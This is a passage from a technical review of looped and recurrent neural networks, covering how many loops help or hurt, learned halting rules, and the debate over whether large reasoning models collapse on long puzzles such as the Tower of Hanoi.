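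The researchers also changed path independence deliberately. Starting the network from random noise, or running it for a random number of loops, during training raised both its path independence score and its accuracy on longer bit strings. Penalising the network for reaching matching states lowered both. This is better evidence that path independence helps than the correlation alone, although each change could also affect accuracy in other ways.

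Path independence also explains why recall matters. A network without recall receives the question only through its starting state. If the network is also path independent, its final state doesn't depend on the starting state, so it can't depend on the question and the network isn't useful. Labovich (2026) similarly proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that the states on which a network without recall can settle can't depend strongly on its input. With recall and a suitable normalisation, a looped transformer can have settled states that are stable and change smoothly with the question.

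Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, built networks that have to settle. For a fixed question, suppose the loop f always brings two states closer together:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖, with K < 1

The researchers rescale the network's weights to keep K, called a Lipschitz constant, below 1. A standard theorem then guarantees that the loop has exactly one settled state and approaches it from any starting point.

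They also keep K close to 1, because information has to last through many loops to cross a large maze. After 100 loops, a difference between two states can still be up to 37% of its original size with K = 0.99, but less than 0.003% with K = 0.9.

Constraining K made small networks far more reliable. The parity networks of Bansal and colleagues had 400 channels per layer. With only 32 channels, 2 of 30 training runs with recall alone got more than 90% of 512-bit strings right, compared with 28 of 30 runs that also constrained K. Bear and colleagues found that the layers of the unconstrained networks tended to enlarge the state. This does little damage over 30 loops, but over several hundred it can produce numbers too large for the computer to represent.

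But a network can settle on a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained their constrained networks on 9×9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers switched to 17×17 mazes for training and 33×33 for testing. On chess puzzles, the constraint made little difference. On random 15-city travelling salesperson problems, where the aim is a short route through every city, the network's routes had an average length of 3.99, compared with 7.5 for random routes and 2.85 for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

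*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) shows that settling reveals little about a network's method. All 64 looped transformers in the study had perfect accuracy on problems of training length, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%. After a network settles, each further loop repeats the same calculation, so studying those loops can't show whether the earlier ones used a general method or a shortcut.

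### How many loops are too many

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when extra loops help a simplified transformer and when they start to hurt. The transformer's task is to determine whether a path joins each pair of nodes in an undirected graph.

The hidden state is a table H with a row and a column for each of the N nodes. It starts as

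H(0) = P = I − L / (2d)

where I is the identity matrix, L is the graph's Laplacian (a matrix that records its edges) and d is the largest number of edges at any node. P describes a random walk in which the walker stays put at least half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbouring node. The entry for nodes i and j in P^m is the probability of being at j after m moves from i. As m grows, the walker becomes equally likely to be at any node it can reach, and the probability stays at zero for the rest.

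Each loop computes

H(t+1) = norm[ (H(t) · W · H(t)ᵀ) · H(t) · V ]

where W and V are the trained weights, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and norm divides each row by its sum. H appears three times on the right, so each loop triples the number of moves. One loop covers 3 moves, two cover 9 and three cover 27.

Under the paper's assumptions, the weights affect the result only through a single number, γ:

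H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

Every entry of E is 1/N, so E contains no information about the graph. If γ is 1, the model computes the random walk exactly. If γ is below 1, each loop also shrinks the information about the graph and moves the table towards E.

Yang and colleagues prove that training with K loops leads to

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here δ is the average squared error that remains after 3^K moves, and κ is one less than the average number of separate components in the training graphs. If K loops aren't quite enough for the walk to spread evenly, the table still contains errors. Shrinking the graph signal slightly also shrinks those errors, so training produces a γ just below 1. This has little effect after K loops, but the exponent roughly triples with every further loop.

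Substituting this γ into the previous formula gives the fraction of the graph signal that remains after T loops:

c(T) = (1 + δ/κ)^(−(3^T − 1)/(3^K − 1))

For illustration, take K = 3 and δ/κ = 0.01, and test the model on a graph with two components of equal size. The model calls two nodes connected if H_ij / √(H_ii · H_jj) is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the paper's experiments. Once the walk has spread evenly, a connected pair scores 1 and an unconnected pair scores (1 − c)/(1 + c):

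| Loops | Moves covered | Signal remaining, c | Score of an unconnected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The model is still right after seven loops, but after eight it declares every pair connected. Training had reduced the signal by only 1%.

There is also a minimum number of loops, because the walk has to spread through each component first. Yang and colleagues prove that the model gets every pair right if T lies in this window:

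log₃( log[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−log ρ) ) < T < log₃( 1 + (3^K − 1) · log[1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)] / log(1 + δ/κ) )

Here s is the number of nodes in the largest component, τ is the threshold, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1. When the walk spreads slowly, ρ is close to 1. Both limits depend on the test graph and the threshold, and the upper limit also depends on training. For the illustration above, the upper limit is about 7.2. The limits are conservative, and in experiments on random graphs the models also succeeded at some loop counts outside the window. If the whole test graph is connected, there is no upper limit, because every pair of nodes is connected and the model can't predict a false connection.

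In the paper's main example, a model was trained with three loops on graphs made of eight separate 4-node paths. On graphs made of two separate 16-node paths, it correctly classified every pair of nodes with six loops. It missed connections when run with too few loops and predicted false ones when run with too many. Three loops correspond to 27 moves, enough to cross the 15 edges between the ends of a 16-node path, but a random walk needs many more moves to spread evenly because it keeps turning back.

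The researchers then trained models on graphs with 8,192 nodes and tested them on paths of up to 4,096 nodes. When the training paths had 13 nodes, the number of training loops made an enormous difference:

| Loops in training | Longest path solved |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 nodes |
| 4 | 56 nodes |
| 5 | 1,000 nodes |
| 6 | 4,096 nodes (the test limit) |

They also lengthened the training paths while keeping training at five loops. With 21-node training paths, the longest path solved fell from 1,000 nodes to 96. With 56-node paths it fell to 31, which is shorter than the training paths. Longer paths leave a larger error after five loops, so γ is lower and the signal fades sooner. Training on harder problems without adding loops therefore reduced the length of path the model could solve. For these figures, the researchers used the test results to choose each model's best loop count at inference.

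More training loops aren't always better either, because they can stop the model from learning. If γ starts at 0.96, about 20% of the signal remains after four loops but less than a millionth after six, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. In the experiments, models with up to four loops learned from this starting point, while those with six or eight stayed close to their initial error. In a second comparison, ten times as much compute was enough for the model to learn with six loops but not with eight. Starting with γ much closer to 1 solved the problem, though it also made the untrained model better.

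The theory leaves out softmax, residual connections (which carry a layer's input forward) and feed-forward layers. It also assumes training on exact averages from symmetric starting weights. Perhaps more importantly, the model has no recall. If γ is below 1, the state approaches E for every graph, so it loses the information about the question, as the argument from path independence predicts. The theory therefore explains overthinking without recall well, but it doesn't show that a network with recall must have an upper limit.

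### Trained models beyond their training depth

The results from trained models are mixed. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a one-layer looped transformer on very hard Sudokus with at most 18 loops. With 18 loops, it solved 52% of new puzzles. Its accuracy peaked at 66% with about 36 loops, then fell to 64% by about 48 loops and stayed there up to 64 loops, the most tested.

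Training had penalised this model for using many loops, so some of the 14-point gain probably restores accuracy lost to the penalty. Sapunov's other working models gained only four to six points and levelled off by loop 28. The test puzzles were also no harder than the training puzzles, so although more loops let the model finish more of them, this doesn't show that it could solve problems that need more steps than its training problems.

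In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) examined how a solver loses correct answers by running a version of TRM, the small recursive puzzle solver, on the same kind of Sudoku. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. After the model solved a puzzle, its state nearly settled but then began to change again, and 36 updates later the model had lost about 20% of its correct solutions. TRM loses these answers even though it re-adds the question as it works, so recall doesn't always prevent overthinking.

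Their own model, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards each new result:

h(t) = h(t−1) + a(t) · (z(t) − h(t−1))

Here z(t) is the block's latest output and a(t) is a number between 0 and 1. The model sets a(t) by comparing a learned score for the new output with earlier outputs' scores, and those earlier scores fade over time. Chen's network uses a gate in a similar way. On puzzles that both models had solved, InfiLoop kept every solution for the same 36 updates. It reached 90.9% after 1,872 layers, kept improving beyond 20,000 steps of computation, and scored 97.9% at its best. Looped Sudoku solvers therefore do not always peak at twice their training depth.

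Language models have gained less from extra loops. In *ARLoop*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models in which each layer can draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. To test extra loops, they trained models of 140 million and 370 million parameters with a random number of loops, at most four, and then ran them with up to eight. The models' predictions of ordinary text improved up to four loops and no further.

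ARLoop's loops differ from one another because every layer in every loop has its own learned query for choosing among earlier results. Loops five to eight therefore needed queries that the model had never learned. Yao and colleagues trained these queries on another 500 million tokens and left everything else fixed, but the extra loops still didn't help.

This is good evidence that better access to earlier results doesn't by itself make extra loops useful. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers measured how well the models predicted web text, and most words in web text probably don't need a long chain of inferences. A model could gain nothing on average from a fifth loop and still need it for a five-step question. The test also didn't include the largest ARLoop model, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained with three loops.

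### Settling or moving on

Most of these remedies try to make the loop settle. This suits a maze or a Sudoku, where the answer should stay the same once the network has found it. But some tasks require a new state at every step. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied one of them, a cellular automaton called Rule 30. It starts with a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updates them all at once:

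new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The row wraps around at the ends. With five cells, 00100 becomes 01110 and then 11001. The researchers trained small transformers to produce the row after 1 to 12 updates, using one loop per update and giving feedback only on the final row.

Rule 30 is an unusually clean test of depth extrapolation because the input has 64 cells however many updates the model has to make. Rule 30 is also chaotic, so a small error spreads quickly. A network whose output stops changing as it iterates must fail, because the row after 13 updates generally differs from the row after 12.

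The plain looped transformer computes

x ← x + Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the change made by the block. It kept at least 95% of rows exactly right up to somewhere between 18 and 31 updates, depending on the training run. Adding recall didn't help, and those models reached only 19 to 25 updates. The next row depends on the current row, so being reminded of the first one is of little use.

The researchers then made one change, which was to keep only 90% of the old state at each loop:

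x ← 0.9x + Δ(x)

All five runs of the version with decay stayed above 95% up to 60 updates, where the main test ended, and on average they got 99.6% of rows exactly right at that point. The two versions have the same number of parameters. In the plain version, the old state carries over at full strength, so an error remains unless the block corrects it. With decay, small errors shrank by about 9% per loop, almost entirely because of the factor of 0.9.

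Six designs with some form of decay reached 60 updates in all 30 runs. In 29 of those runs, more than half the rows were still exactly right after 1,000 updates. But when the researchers added decay to a model with a gate on each update, only two of five runs reached 60 updates.

So a loop can stay accurate without settling, but its errors must shrink. Kavuncu and Hafez describe this as contraction towards the set of valid states instead of towards a single state. Two of the six successful designs borrowed their scaling from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which uses it to help looped transformers settle and stops the loop once they do. Models trained on Rule 30 with the same scaling kept advancing correctly. The training task therefore determines whether such a loop settles or keeps advancing, while the scaling keeps its errors small.

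A loop should settle on an answer only if the question determines when the work is finished. In the cycle task, a network can walk the cycle until it reaches the target or returns to the start, then keep that answer. In Rule 30, the first row doesn't specify which later row the user wants. The loop count does, so one extra loop gives a wrong answer even if every update is correct.

Decay is also a disadvantage when a task depends on earlier states. In a second experiment, the models ran Rule 30 for up to 20 updates and then had to reproduce an earlier row. The plain model recalled 54% of rows exactly, and no model with a fixed rate of decay did better. Two models with learned gates recalled about 70%, because a gate can keep some information for longer than the rest. One of them, LSTM-UT, adds a small gated memory to the loop and was the only design in the leading group for both extrapolation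 and recall. But the models with gates recalled rows reliably for only seven to nine updates.

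## Whether choosing when to stop adds anything

A looped network often works only within a certain range of loop counts, so it needs a way to choose a count in that range. A good choice could save computation on easy problems or let the network solve harder ones. The choice could also change what the network learns, because the loop count in training determines which states the loss covers. An experiment can show any one of these effects without the others.

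### Rules for stopping

The simplest halting rule is to run a fixed number of loops, such as 20, on every problem. Another rule bases the number of loops on the input, for example one loop per digit, much as Fan and colleagues did. A third stops when the output settles, and Kohli and colleagues' version also requires some confidence in the answer.

Other stopping rules are learned. Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) uses halting scores like those in Veerabadran and colleagues' image networks, and stops once they add up to almost 1. With scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after the third loop and produces its output by averaging the three states with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last weight is reduced to 0.5 so that the weights add up to 1. Training also penalizes running longer. Whoever trains the network sets the size of that penalty, so the number of loops depends partly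 on that choice and not just on the problem's difficulty.

PonderNet, a method from 2021, treats the score as a probability. If r_t is the chance of stopping after loop t, given that the network hasn't stopped already, then

P(stop after loop t) = r_t · (1 − r_1) · (1 − r_2) · … · (1 − r_(t−1))

For example, if the first three values of r are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the network stops after the first loop 10% of the time, after the second 45% and after the third 36%, which leaves 9% for later loops. In training, PonderNet averages the loss over all the loops, weighted by these probabilities.

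Kuo and colleagues' method, RL-Halting, uses the same formula but trains it differently. For each training problem, it draws one loop count at random from the distribution and computes the loss only on the answer after that many loops. If this loss is lower than the recent average, training makes that count more likely for similar inputs. A small bonus for randomness makes the rule less likely to settle on a single count.

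### Choosing the loop count with the right answer

Kuo and colleagues compared four ways of setting the loop count in training: always 20, equal to the input length, a random number within five of the input length, and RL-Halting. Every model looped the same three-layer block, added the input again at each loop, and had no positional encodings. The tasks were binary addition, a task on strings of brackets, listing a string's distinct symbols, and copying. The models were trained on inputs shorter than 20 and tested on inputs of length 20 to 60, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole output was right.

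The researchers scored the models in two ways. Oracle accuracy tries every loop count up to two more than the input length, and counts a problem as solved if the output is right after any of them. This uses the correct answer to choose when to stop, which a deployed model can't do. The other score uses a rule that a deployed model could follow: 20 loops for the first kind of model, the input length for the next two, and the most probable count, up to 30, for RL-Halting. Each cell below gives oracle accuracy, then accuracy with the usable rule:

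| Loop count in training | Addition | Brackets | Distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% / 17.8% | 84.6% / 51.8% | 66.1% / 24.4% | 62.3% / 33.0% |
| Input length | 22.1% / 14.3% | 66.6% / 34.2% | 78.5% / 64.5% | 68.7% / 43.8% |
| Within 5 of input length | 30.9% / 29.6% | 88.2% / 85.4% | 73.2% / 68.8% | 55.9% / 54.4% |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% / 39.2% | 97.5% / 93.2% | 82.8% / 77.5% | 43.2% / 41.3% |

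Oracle scores can greatly overstate what a model can do in practice. The model always trained with 20 loops listed the distinct symbols correctly at some loop count 66% of the time, but only 24% of the time with its own stopping rule. The best method can also differ. On copying, training with loop counts matched to the input length has the highest oracle score, but training with random loop counts scores highest by more than 10 points with a usable stopping rule.

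The problem would be worse on a yes-or-no task, where oracle scoring would mark every problem correct for a model that changed its answer once during each loop run. A lucky match is much less likely here because the output is a long string. Most of the gap probably comes from models that reach the right output and then change it, or that need a different number of loops than their rule gives.

An oracle score still helps us find out whether a model contains a computation that works on longer inputs, but it is a poor estimate of how well the model would do without someone checking its answers. The same caution applies to the path lengths that Yang and colleagues reported for their simplified transformer, because they used test results to choose each model's best loop count.

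### How stopping changes what a network learns

Kuo and colleagues varied the order of the training data while keeping the starting weights fixed, then varied the starting weights while keeping the order fixed. In both cases, runs with similar in-distribution accuracy performed differently on longer sums. Raising the fixed count from 10 to 20 improved average accuracy on longer sums but also increased the variation between runs.

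The training schedule had a large effect on this variation. The table shows the standard deviation of oracle accuracy between runs, in percentage points, from 32 runs on addition and 18 on each of the other tasks:

| Loop count in training | Addition | Brackets | Distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 7.4 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 27.7 |
| Input length | 9.9 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
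| Within 5 of input length | 5.9 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| RL-Halting | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Training with random loop counts also made each model's output change less from one loop to the next at inference, which is why the two scores for these models are so close.

Kuo and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) after k loops is

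G_k = G + e_k

where G is common to nearby loop counts and e_k is specific to one of them. If training averages over m counts, the squared size of the specific part that remains is at most

B² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Here B is the largest size of any e_k, and ρ measures how closely the specific parts at different counts align in direction. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0, and averaging over the 11 counts in a full window divides the limit by 11. Training then depends less on the peculiarities of any one stopping point.

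To test this, the researchers replaced the random loop count with a loss averaged over every count in the window. On addition, the standard deviation was 3.9 points, lower than with random counts, so covering several nearby loop counts is enough to stabilise training without randomness. Random counts gave slightly higher average accuracy, though.

Stability doesn't guarantee extrapolation, because the common part G may lead to a method that fails on longer inputs. On copying, for example, RL-Halting made the runs agree closely, but its oracle accuracy was the lowest of the four methods, at 43.2%.

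Learned stopping is also sensitive to its settings. On addition, RL-Halting had an oracle accuracy of 12.5% without the bonus for randomness, 45.0% with a small bonus and 31.4% with a large one. A version trained in the style of PonderNet reached 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a loop count with a slightly higher probability gets more weight in the loss, so it improves faster and becomes even more likely, until the stopping rule almost always picks the same count. But they tuned the bonus more thoroughly for their own method, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to PonderNet.

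This is good evidence that stopping rules affect what small looped networks learn, because it comes from many runs and a direct test of the explanation. It is weaker evidence about reasoning steps, because the tests use longer inputs, which may not require many more steps. In binary addition with random digits, a carry passes through each further digit with probability one half, so long chains of carries are rare. A network that adds all the digits in parallel may need only slightly more loops for 60 digits than for 20. This could explain why RL-Halting worked as well with at most 10 loops in training (48.7%) as with at most 20 (45.0%).

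### Whether halting adds reasoning steps

Abnar, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity*, designed a task that varies the number of steps without changing the length of the input. Each problem is a list of numbers that point to positions in the list. The model starts at the first number, follows the pointers as long as they lead forward, and gives the last number it reaches. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, the first number leads to position 3, the 4 there leads to position 4, and the 2 there points backwards, so the answer is 2. The model gets no advance indication of how many steps a problem needs. In the main experiment, the list had 100 numbers up to 1,000, and the model also had to take remainders after dividing by 100.

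The researchers trained transformers on problems with one to four hops and tested them on five to nine. They varied two things separately, whether all the layers shared weights and whether ACT chose how many to use:

| | Fixed depth | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each layer | Accuracy fell quickly as hops increased | Same accuracy, with fewer layers |
| Shared weights | Accuracy held up much better | Better still |

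Learned halting improved accuracy only when the layers shared weights. Without sharing, a harder problem may require later layers that were rarely used in training, whereas a model with shared weights reuses the same block in every loop.

However, ACT may have helped by varying the loop count during training rather than by finding the right stopping point. Kuo and colleagues found that varying the count can help by itself. A better control would share weights and train with random loop counts, then run a fixed number of loops at inference.

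Abnar and colleagues got their best results by also making the shared block more flexible. In their model, Hyper-UT, a small network uses the current state to mix the next layer's weights from a shared collection, so different loops can perform different operations. Hyper-UT was more accurate than the plain looped model, and its number of layers matched the number of hops more closely. Making the plain looped model wider also improved accuracy, which suggests that the block had been too small for the task.

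The gains from halting look modest in *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026). The task uses cellular automata like Rule 30, but the model has to work out the rule from ten successive rows of 20 cells and predict the row one, two, three or four updates later. Each new cell depends on five cells in the previous row, which allows about 4.3 billion rules, and none of the test rules appeared in training.

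A four-layer transformer got 95% of rows exactly right when predicting one update ahead, but only 40% at two updates and less than 25% at three or four. With ACT, which let each layer repeat up to four times, it did much better at two updates but still failed at three. Rodkin and colleagues conclude that ACT adds about one step. Reinforcement learning, which let the model write intermediate tokens, extended its range to three updates. Training it to write out every intermediate row gave over 90% accuracy up to four updates.

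Most of these experiments used a separately trained model for each number of updates. A failure at three updates therefore means the model couldn't learn three-step problems, not that it failed to extrapolate to them.

They also tested whether varying the number of steps mattered by repeating each layer exactly three times, about the most that ACT had used. When the models trained only on the final row, fixed repetition did about as well as ACT overall. It did better than ACT for the ordinary transformer at two and three updates, but worse at two updates for a transformer with an added memory. When the models trained to output all the intermediate rows at once, ACT did better for both. So part of ACT's benefit comes from extra computation, as Fojo and colleagues found for recurrent networks. Learned halting had a clearer advantage over a fixed number of steps in the image cycles task.

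The evidence that halting helps models solve harder problems is moderate at best. Halting helps some networks with shared weights, but few of the experiments separate the effect of choosing when to stop from the effects of extra computation or more varied training.

### Halting in HRM and TRM

HRM, the puzzle solver with fast and slow networks, learns when to halt, but its published code does not use that rule in testing and runs all 16 rounds. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, instead stopped the model once it estimated a better than even chance that its current answer was right. The first version of their paper reports that accuracy on very hard Sudokus rose from 55% to over 90%, and that the model also did better on mazes. They think the extra rounds had been undoing correct answers.

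Overthinking could explain the whole gain on Sudoku only if HRM lost nearly two in five of the solutions it finds. This is possible, but Li and colleagues measured a much smaller loss for TRM, 20%, even after running it well past its best point. Measuring the accuracy of a single trained HRM after each of its 16 rounds would show whether overthinking explains the gain.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, concluded instead that refinement matters more in training than at inference. On abstract grid puzzles, allowing two rounds of refinement in training instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Learned halting in training gave results within a few points of always training with 16 rounds. ARC Prize left open whether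 halting at inference could improve accuracy.

Ge and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of this. But the two tests used different puzzles, and ARC Prize varied the number of rounds during inference without testing the learned stopping rule during inference, so both results could be right.

More recent evidence from Sudoku favours running longer, at least for some models. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) simplified TRM to a single state, with some parts that change quickly and others that change slowly. The model learned when to halt during training, with a limit of 16 rounds, but ran for a fixed number of rounds in testing. It solved 85.1% of the Sudokus with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. Accuracy kept rising up to four times the training limit, so stopping early can't be essential for high accuracy on these puzzles.

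A halting signal can also help choose between answers. Glass and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses the time to halt as a measure of confidence, running several models on the same Sudoku and taking the answer of whichever halts first. This method reached 97% accuracy.

These results, like the earlier scores on these puzzles, don't measure depth extrapolation. They show that halting in training is useful, but it remains unclear whether halting at inference improves accuracy.

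### Saving computation

The evidence that learned halting can reduce computation is stronger. On ordinary photo recognition, Abnar and colleagues' adaptive model matched the accuracy of a 12-layer vision transformer while using an average of two layers and about a fifth of the arithmetic. When HRM was trained on Sudoku, halting reduced the average from 16 rounds per puzzle to fewer than two, so the model could train on many more puzzles in the same time. HRM's halting rule required an extra pass through the network at each training step. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed this pass from TRM by training the model to predict whether its current answer is right. This version scored 87.4% on Sudoku, compared with 86.1% for TRM with HRM's rule.

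Some of these savings don't require an adaptive rule. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) read out one trained TRM's answers after each step of its recursion. On the abstract grid puzzles, it scored 38.25% after one step, 40.38% after two and 40.50% after four, and running it for up to six steps didn't change the score. Stopping after two steps instead of four on every puzzle would therefore lower accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. Solving 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle in parallel and taking a vote helped much more than extra steps, raising the model's score from 29.25% to 40.00%.

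The saving can also disappear when problems run in batches. Kuo and colleagues trained on batches of 64 and had to run each batch for as long as its longest problem needed. Matching the loop count to the input length therefore took an average of 18.97 loops per batch, compared with 20 for the fixed count. RL-Halting always ran all 20 loops in training because it needed the full distribution of stopping times, and the researchers say they didn't design it to save compute. Glass and colleagues avoid most of this waste in training by replacing each puzzle in the batch as soon as it halts.

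## Whether large reasoning models hit a limit on long problems

Large reasoning models are language models trained, mostly with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models control the length of this chain, so they could spend more computation on problems that need more steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to almost zero past a certain size, and near that size the chains of thought began to get shorter. Critics attributed these results to the test itself, and their criticism was partly correct.

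### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
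- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges blocks into a target stack, moving only the top block of any stack. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

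On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. But the number of moves predicted failure poorly across different puzzles. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 crossings), sometimes going wrong as early as the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

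The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed. The fall was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude, and the models mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Both kinds failed on the large ones.

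Putting an algorithm in the prompt didn't help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied the standard recursive procedure, which moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the rest back on top. The model still has to keep track of its place in many nested subproblems, but it doesn't have to discover anything, so its failure is reasonable evidence that it has trouble carrying out a known method. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends. The model still has to search for the solution, so its failure is much weaker evidence of the same problem.

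### Which objections hold for which puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, blames the failures on the design of the experiment. The objections apply to different puzzles:

| Puzzle | Objection | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | The list of moves exceeds the output limit | From 13 disks |
| Tower of Hanoi | Models choose to abbreviate long lists | Perhaps on smaller towers, but it doesn't explain illegal moves |
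| River Crossing | The puzzle has no solution | From six pairs, with a boat for three |
| Blocks World | The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find | Perhaps at every size |
| Checker Jumping | No specific objection | |

Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move. At that rate, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for a 12-disk tower (about 41,000 tokens) but not for a 13-disk tower (about 82,000). The eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit, but argues that they chose to stop early. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

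Choosing to abbreviate could also explain some of the fall in thinking tokens. But the moves in an abbreviated list should still be right, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The River Crossing objection is correct, because the original test wrongly counted models as failing when they didn't solve puzzles that have no solution. The revised paper leaves out River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main River Crossing result still holds, because the models already failed at puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

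In Blocks World, fast methods can find a nearly shortest solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for it. The simulator accepted any valid solution, but the models weren't told this. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution. The reply doesn't specifically explain why models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

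Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. The models evidently know the method, or at least the textbook program for it, but the test didn't measure whether they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

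Accuracy does collapse on at least three of the four puzzles, at sizes where the models had room to write out the answer. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models seem to fail at carrying out the steps.

### Errors that add up

Small errors compound, as *Faith and Fate* argues. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n moves in a row right with probability pⁿ. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so an even chance of solving it requires p to be about 99.93%. With 20 disks, an even chance requires an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves.

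Compounding errors explain much of the apparent cliff. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy drops suddenly on a graph of disks even if the error rate never changes. With p = 99.5%, for example:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

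The same error rate can't explain a failure after 11 river crossings. The model has to search for a safe crossing each time, so p is presumably much lower there.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to make a more hopeful point. The number of steps that a model can complete with an even chance is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make a model useful on tasks ten times as long.

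All of these figures depend on mistakes being independent. Sinha and colleagues tested whether they are, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7.

Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes first answered directly, without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't just due to earlier errors carried forward in the total.

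To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation wasn't causing their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose. Errors in its earlier answers make an ordinary language model more likely to err again, and larger models were no less prone to this. The independence assumption is therefore wrong for these models, and pⁿ overestimates their success rate.

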